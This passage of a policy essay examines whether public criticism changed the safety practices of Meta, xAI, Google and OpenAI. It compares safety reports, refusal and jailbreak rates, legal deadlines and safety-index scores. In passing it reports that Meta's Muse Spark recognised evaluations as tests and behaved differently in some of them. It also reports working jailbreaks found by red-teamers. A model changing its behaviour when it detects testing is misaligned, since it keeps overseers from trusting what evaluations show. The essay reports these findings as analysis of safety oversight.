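With Muse Spark, Meta introduced a new safety framework and promised "Safety & Preparedness Reports" that would include its reasons for release decisions. The launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), summarised Meta's findings and referred readers to the full report as though it were already available. But Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* described the report as "upcoming", consistent with its date of 28 April. The delay was nearly as long as Google's for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, though Meta's users had a summary in the meantime.

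Meta's full report, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, came late but runs to more than 150 pages. In it, Meta classed the model without safeguards as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because the company could not rule out that the model would substantially help somebody carry out an attack. Meta therefore added refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse. In testing, the system it was about to release refused 98.0% of the requests in a biology test called BioTIER and 99.4% of those in a chemical-weapons test.

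Meta reports that no rival did better on either test. The comparison favours Meta because it tested the rival models through their APIs, without the extra protections in the rivals' own apps. Meta's absolute figures and its account of its outside testers are more useful. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had examined. Meta followed up and found signs that this recognition changed the model's behaviour in three of twenty evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Other testers, hired to attack the model, found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them before the launch. Marks and Stein-Perlman had wanted to see this kind of evidence from xAI.

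Meta also published its weak results. Automated attackers that adapted over several messages succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark complied with 26% of the tasks in AgentHarm, only slightly fewer than Grok 4.20. Meta argued that the agent results mattered little for now, because the model could not yet use tools that users connected to it.

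That excuse no longer applied in July, when Meta began selling Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers who could build agents with it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) are dated the same day. Meta could not rule out "high" capability in hacking either, so it added safeguards against it. The model's refusal scores for biology and chemistry held at 97.7% and 99.8%. Jailbreaks now succeeded 0.5% of the time, and the model complied with 3.4% of requests in a checked subset of AgentHarm. The report gives the earlier model's jailbreak rate as 25.2%, not 44.6%, so Meta had evidently changed the test, but the improvement is large from either figure. Unlike xAI, Meta kept reporting AgentHarm results after a bad one.

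On Meta's own evidence, Muse Spark had a working safeguard and its successor kept it, which is the sixth grade on the scale used here. The record after July is less complete. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) counted four Muse Spark releases in five months, and no full safety report for the last two is confirmed. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the company held back the model's strongest reasoning setting until it had finished "additional safety testing", though Artificial Analysis reported that some of Meta's partners already had that setting in a limited preview.

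A bigger doubt concerns Muse Spark Open, a version whose parameters developers can download and modify. According to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*, Meta says it has strong built-in safeguards. But Meta can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers, and they can try to remove its refusals through further training. Meta's April report expressly excludes that danger because it assumes attackers don't have the model's parameters. The good results for the closed models are therefore weak evidence about the safety of the open one.

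With Muse Wonder, Meta went back to publishing a shorter model card first and promising a full report "soon". Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that the card covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, and that Meta again could not rule out that the model would reach the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. The card already included Meta's conclusions on the most dangerous capabilities, while Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had left out such conclusions.

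Meta does not credit its critics with any of this. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need stronger protections, and by Meta's own tests Muse Spark was capable enough to need them. The company had also rebuilt its AI operation in the year since Llama 4. That long interval and Meta's silence in 2025 make it hard to attribute the change to the complaints about Llama 4. The comparison with OpenAI is also uneven, because OpenAI's GPT-5 models already had biological safeguards and so had less room for improvement. But Meta argued less with its critics than OpenAI did and made the larger visible improvement, so a company's readiness to answer critics is a poor guide to whether its safeguards will change.

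## How the cases compare, and what else could explain the changes

The table lists the nine cases by date. The grades run from 1 (no response) to 6 (a safeguard kept for later models).

| Case | Critics | Demand | First response | Highest grade | Did it last? | Law or money in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research, February 2025 | Commentators, a petition | The system card | Kept to its own schedule | 3, a document | Mostly, but GPT-4.1 had no report | None known |
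| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Journalists, then 63 British legislators | A safety report; later a timetable and details of outside testers | Called the release experimental | 3 at the time; 5 with Gemini 4 Argon, on Google's own evidence | Prompt cards did; the timetable never came | EU duties from August 2025 |
| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | Safety researchers | A fuller report | None recorded | 6, with Muse Spark 1.1 | Until July 2026; no full report confirmed since | Rebuilt AI business; California law |
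| OpenAI, GPT-4.1, April 2025 | A former employee, researchers | A safety report, or an admission that policy had changed | Declined | 2, a statement | OpenAI never withdrew the exemption | None known |
| xAI, Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Members of both houses of Congress | An account of its tests | Paused the account and apologised | 3, the published prompt | Unclear | Embarrassment before a launch |
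| xAI, Grok 4, July 2025 | Marks and Barak | Test results and safeguards | Denied that it had run no tests | 5, with Grok 4.1 | Partly: some cards came late, and filters may not cover every product | Its own overdue promise; EU duties |
| xAI, Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Senators, regulators, attorneys general | An end to the images | Warned users, then added a paywall | Short of 5: testers still got images past the limits | Tightened for British users | National blocks, threat of fines |
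| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The Midas Project | The safeguards in OpenAI's own framework | Disputed the reading | 2, a statement | No change known | California law |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Two senators | Details of incidents, information for federal agencies | Pointed to its published report | 2, a statement | Unclear | Senate investigation |

Companies reached the low grades quickly, since they can issue a statement in a day and a document in a few weeks. No company reached the fifth grade until about four months after the complaint, and Google and Meta took more than a year. In that time new laws took effect and the models became much more capable, so the higher grades are harder to credit to the critics.

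### Four tests of cause

1. Timing. Did the change follow the criticism, and how closely? A change that the company had already promised or begun owes less to the critics.
2. Fit. Did the company do what the critics asked, or something that a regulator or customer would have wanted instead?
3. Stated reason. Did the company explain the change?
4. The alternative. Would it have happened anyway? One can look at what the company did when nobody was complaining, and at what other companies did under the same laws.

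The timing of a change can rule out an explanation but can't establish one. A company's failure to mention its critics is weak evidence that they had no influence, since companies rarely admit to giving way. Its stated reasons count for more when it names a law, because its lawyers will want that on record. What would have happened without the criticism matters most and is hardest to judge, as nobody can observe how July 2025 would have gone without the posts about Grok.

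### xAI's calendar

Law competes most directly with criticism in xAI's case, because several of its safety documents appeared close to an official date.

| What xAI did | Date | Official date nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Published its draft safety framework | 10 February 2025 | The Paris summit, the Seoul commitments' deadline for frameworks, opened that day |
| Announced it would sign part of the EU's Code of Practice | 31 July 2025 | The European Commission had asked companies to sign before 1 August |
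| Issued the Grok 4 model card and a finished framework | 20 August 2025 | EU duties had begun on 2 August |
| Issued a new framework | 30 December 2025 | California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| Revised that framework | 30 June 2026 | The Commission could fine developers from 2 August 2026 |

Even a voluntary pledge led xAI to publish a document on the due date when the pledge set a deadline, but the pledges to report on models had no deadline.

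The European duties come from the EU's AI Act, which regulates "general-purpose" models such as Grok and Gemini. The Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, on 10 July 2025, the day after xAI launched Grok 4. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google as a signatory to the whole Code and xAI as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter, so xAI must show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that other parts of the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

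xAI announced its decision about two weeks after Marks and Barak posted, but the Commission offers a better explanation of the date. In its *General FAQ* (2025), it promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time, and warned that companies outside the Code might face more requests for information and for access to their models. A company in xAI's position had good reason to sign whether or not anyone had criticised Grok 4.

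It is less clear that European law produced the Grok 4 card. The evidence that it did is that xAI published the card 18 days after the duties began and mentioned customers in the EU. The safety chapter also requires a framework (AI Safety Newsletter, *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), and xAI issued one the same day as the card.

Three facts count against the legal explanation. The act gave developers until August 2027 to make models already on the European market comply, a grace period that Maynard (2026) describes for the required summaries of training data. The Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. And under the safety chapter, a company sends its full report on a model to the Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. xAI could therefore probably have satisfied the Commission in August 2025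 without publishing anything. But the words "now available to our customers, including in the EU" leave open the possibility that Grok 4 reached European customers only after 2 August. In that case the duties applied at once, and the legal explanation is stronger.

xAI's February promise, by then 102 days overdue, explains the finished framework fairly well. It doesn't explain the card, since xAI had released every earlier Grok without one.

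Rival researchers were also not the only ones asking for a model card. On 17 July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised xAI in its AI Safety Index to publish its evaluations in model cards and strengthen its draft framework. xAI did both within five weeks. The complaint predated Grok 4, because the reviewers had finished scoring before the model came out. The card followed the criticism and matched what critics had asked for, and the law only partly explains why xAI made it public. European law may well have made xAI assemble the material, which would have made it easy to answer the critics by publishing it.

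The first filters are better evidence that the critics had an effect. An outsider noticed them on 15 July 2025, six days after the launch and before any European duty applied. The Grok 4 card gives the model's strong biological abilities as the reason for its weapons filters, but those abilities were the same at launch, so they can't explain why the filters were missing then. Between the launch and 15 July, people had complained in public about the model's answers, though xAI may have been finishing work it had already planned.

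### What SB 53 changed at xAI

California's SB 53 easily meets the tests as an explanation for xAI's December framework. xAI dated the framework two days before the law took effect, stated near the top that it complies with the law, and copied the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which no critic had asked for. The definition covers any risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

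However, the new framework kept the old one's two numerical limits, one on restricted questions about biology and chemistry and the other on MASK, the honesty test. Two xAI models had exceeded the MASK limit since August, but xAI did not explain in the framework what should happen when a model exceeds it. xAI also did not say whether the limit on restricted questions applies when users attempt jailbreaks, which Stein-Perlman had asked in August. Under transparency, xAI listed information that it "may publish".

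SB 53 goes further than the White House and Seoul pledges by setting a deadline for reports. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to others for use, except when access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. These terms are close to what the British legislators had asked Google to accept.

The deadline does not seem to have made xAI publish on time, since people could use both Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 before their cards appeared. xAI could argue that the Grok 4.20 beta falls under the exception, or that a given release isn't a new frontier model under the law. No authority has publicly found a violation. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is a small amount for a company of xAI's size.

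The Commission's power to fine, which began in August 2026, has a similarly mixed record. xAI's June 2026 framework used terms from the Code's safety chapter, which is consistent with xAI preparing for that date, but xAI may simply revise the document every six months. xAI then published the Grok 4.6 card within five days of the model's release. But no card is confirmed for Grok 4.7, which xAI released seven weeks after the power began.

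Companies also publish documents because of laws, including some that nobody in these disputes demanded. xAI has published a summary of the data it used to train Grok 4.5 and 4.6, as the AI Act requires. Maynard found that such filings make companies easier to compare but rest on unaudited figures in very broad bands. xAI's summary, for example, puts the number of training images in the band "more than 1 billion". A company can publish a document with little detail whether it is responding to a legal duty or to public embarrassment.

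### Google and European law

Google published both Gemini 2.5 Pro cards in April 2025, more than three months before the European duties began and before California's law existed. These laws therefore can't explain the cards, unless Google was preparing for them.

It is a stronger alternative explanation for what Google did later. A statement issued with the Code, reproduced in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro among the advanced models that the strictest duties cover. Google signed the Code with reservations, and Agence Europe quotes its concern about steps that slow approvals and "requirements that expose trade secrets". Gemini 3 Pro was the first Google flagship model released in Europe after the duties began. The Code's safety chapter expects signatories, with some exceptions, to have qualified outsiders evaluate models of this kind. Google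 therefore had a legal reason to bring in outside testers before that launch, as the British legislators had wanted.

Neither the Code nor any law in force in November 2025 required Google to name those testers publicly. Google named them anyway, giving the same four names it had given TIME in August. The letter therefore explains this disclosure, since no legal requirement does.

Across companies, signing the Code is a poor predictor of safety performance. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute records that Meta declined to sign, yet Meta's safeguards improved most. Mistral, a French developer, signed all of it and ranked last of nine companies for safety. xAI signed the safety chapter and fell from fourth place to seventh. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Act also binds companies that don't sign the Code, and some of Mistral's models may be too small for the strictest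 rules.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) found no public release that developers delayed or withheld in Europe in the first five months of 2026, although they gave some specialised models only to selected organisations. One might expect a burdensome law to cause such delays, but perhaps the companies had built proper compliance departments, or regulators had made the rules clearer. The Commission also could not issue fines during those months, so the finding is weak evidence of how the law would affect releases when fully enforced.

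### New York, the stock market and more capable models

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can explain only changes made in preparation for it. It gives a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", compared with 15 days in California. Both laws define such incidents narrowly, as those involving a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened during a test and caused no reported injuries, so it might not have qualified. The senators who wrote to OpenAI asked for more than either law would have given them.

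SpaceX's stock listing came before Grok 4.5. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them, which could explain why xAI's wording became more cautious, saying that filters "may" be present on "some" products. The listing would also explain why xAI began to write its safety reports partly for buyers. But the only evidence for this explanation is that it fits the timing and the changes, and a company's lawyers would have reacted to SB 53 in much the same way.

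Government purchasing explains almost none of the changes. Federal agencies extended their use of Grok while lawmakers objected to it, and no known contract required xAI to add a safeguard against misuse.

Rising capability is the reason companies most often give. Google cites it to explain its longer reports and Meta to explain its stronger protections, and Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4 shows that a company can respond to rising capability without being shamed into it. The explanation fits Meta best, because Meta released its new safeguards with a model it had rated "high risk" without them. It fits xAI less well. As Grok's virology scores rose, xAI described its filters in vaguer terms and called the model's dangerous knowledge "sub-threshold". Rising capability gives a company a reason to add protection, but the company also decides what level of capability requires it.

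### What the scorecards measure

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments stops at the end of 2024, so it gives a baseline but can't show change. Seven of the nine companies in the July 2026 index had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published a safety framework. More than a year after the deadline, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had not. The five that had are all American and attract constant attention from the English-language press, which is consistent with the view that scrutiny matters, but they are also the companies with the most staff and money for such work.

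The institute's index allows a rough comparison over time. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that the index's purpose "is not to shame anybody", in an article reposted as *AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In that first edition, Meta failed and only Anthropic scored above D+. The next three editions give scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
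|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |

Google's score rose by 0.32 between the first two of these editions, a period that includes the British letter. OpenAI received no such letter and its score rose by 0.21, so at most about a third of Google's gain seems specific to Google. That difference is too small to support a strong conclusion, since the European duties began in the same months and the institute also changed some indicators.

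xAI published its first safety report and its first finished framework between July and December 2025, and its overall score still fell slightly. The new documents did help where one would expect: its grade for risk assessment rose from F to D. By July 2026 that grade had slipped to D-, and xAI had lost more ground in governance and information sharing. The reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releases, which is much the same complaint that Stein-Perlman had made eleven months earlier. They judged xAI on Grok 4.1 and on evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the better refusal results of Grok 4.5 and 4.6 came too late to count.

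The scores are an imperfect measure of safety. Panels of six reviewers in 2025 and seven in 2026 graded companies mostly on public evidence, and the institute says it can't verify companies' claims. A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing more. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, by answering its survey or endorsing a statement it backs against superintelligence. Cumming (2025) presented the first five survey responses as a win for transparency. xAI did not answer the survey for the July 2026 edition.

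### Research on naming and shaming

Researchers have studied public criticism of governments for much longer than criticism of AI developers. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton compared the conduct of 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 with the criticism they had received from the United Nations, human rights groups and the press. Criticized governments often strengthened political rights afterwards, for instance by improving elections, but they rarely reduced killings and torture, which sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton suggests that some governments lack control over the worst abuses, while others improve in one area to offset continued abuse in another.

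Under criticism, a repressive government may pass an election law but continue to torture people. Somewhat similarly, an AI company may publish a model card but not add a misuse filter. In both cases, the easier reform satisfies some of the critics. xAI's record looks like this in places, since it published cards and frameworks while it dropped the tests on which its agents did worst. The motives differ, however, because xAI gains nothing from a user who builds a weapon, and adding a filter is a much smaller sacrifice for it than giving up repression would be for a dictator.

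In *Shaming and Blaming* (2012), Amanda Murdie and David Davis found that criticism by human rights organisations improved government behaviour, but that the effect depended on the organisations having a presence inside the country or on pressure from other states and groups. The events of January 2026 fit this finding rather well. xAI ignored the senators' letter of July 2025, which carried no penalty, but gave way over the images when the critics had the support of national blocks and regulators.

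Research on companies is more encouraging. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred firms after an agency rated their environmental records. Firms with poor ratings later improved more than others, mainly if they were in heavily regulated industries or could make inexpensive improvements. Meta's rise from an F fits that result, but xAI's fall does not.

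Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) suggests that studying each case separately could miss effects on other companies. In 2009, the American workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers it had fined above a certain amount. Johnson compared the effects of fines just above and just below that threshold. Other workplaces nearby broke fewer rules after a press release, and he estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same result. If AI companies behave similarly, Google and OpenAI may have become more punctual partly because they saw critics name xAI, and looking only at xAI would understate the effect of the criticism. Unlike Marks and Barak, though, the agency could back its press releases with inspections and legal penalties.

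### The best case that criticism helped

The account most favourable to the critics starts with Grok 4. xAI had published no safety report for any model, but it published its first within six weeks of the launch. It added filters within days on the subjects critics had raised, and by November it was publishing the filters' failure rates, which no law required. Google named its testers only after the legislators and a journalist pressed it. The critics also made later failures easier to see, since outsiders could compare Grok 4.20 with Grok 4 only because xAI had published results from the same tests for both.

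Critics may have had more influence through law. Outrage over Grok's images helped bring about the EU's ban on tools that undress people, which also applies to companies that no critic has named. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reversed its public position on California's rules. The duties in SB 53 closely follow the promises that critics had accused companies of breaking, but with a deadline. On 9 July 2025, before xAI launched Grok 4, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, announced amendments requiring published safety protocols, so the posts about that model can't have prompted the idea. That spring's complaints about Google and OpenAI came early enough that they could have helped.

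### The best case that it did not

The timing of some changes gives a reason to doubt that criticism caused them. xAI's frameworks and its European signature followed its own promises and official dates. Google had promised a fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro before the first complaints about its sparse model card, and OpenAI published the Deep Research system card on the schedule it had set at launch. The one company that reached the sixth grade had not visibly responded to criticism.

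Critics also had little effect on the most demanding commitments, such as the promises to pause development that four leading companies had weakened or dropped by July 2026. Axios concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. In the July 2025 index, Anthropic was the only assessed company credited with human trials of biological risk. A year later the reviewers found that no company had run such a trial for the flagship model under review, although these trials come closest to measuring how much a model would help an attacker. They also found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety tests, partly because companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. If years of public attention had been pushing companies towards stronger protection, it should have shown in these areas.

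These commitments might have eroded faster without the critics. The published evidence can't settle that, because most of the measurements come from the companies, which keep changing their tests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a scorecard dated 1 December 2026, could make the next episode easier to judge. It puts the same harmful requests, and harmless ones on the same subjects, to models from many companies, and adds common jailbreak techniques to some of the requests. It tests closed models through the companies' own commercial interfaces, so any filters there affect the scores. Open models run without filters on Artificial Analysis's own machines, as an attacker could run them. The scorecard covers weapons, hacking, self-harm and child safety, and leaves subtler harms for later versions. No equivalent scores exist for July 2025, so it can't show what Marks and Barak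 achieved, but it gives anyone who criticises a company in 2027 a measurement from before the complaint.
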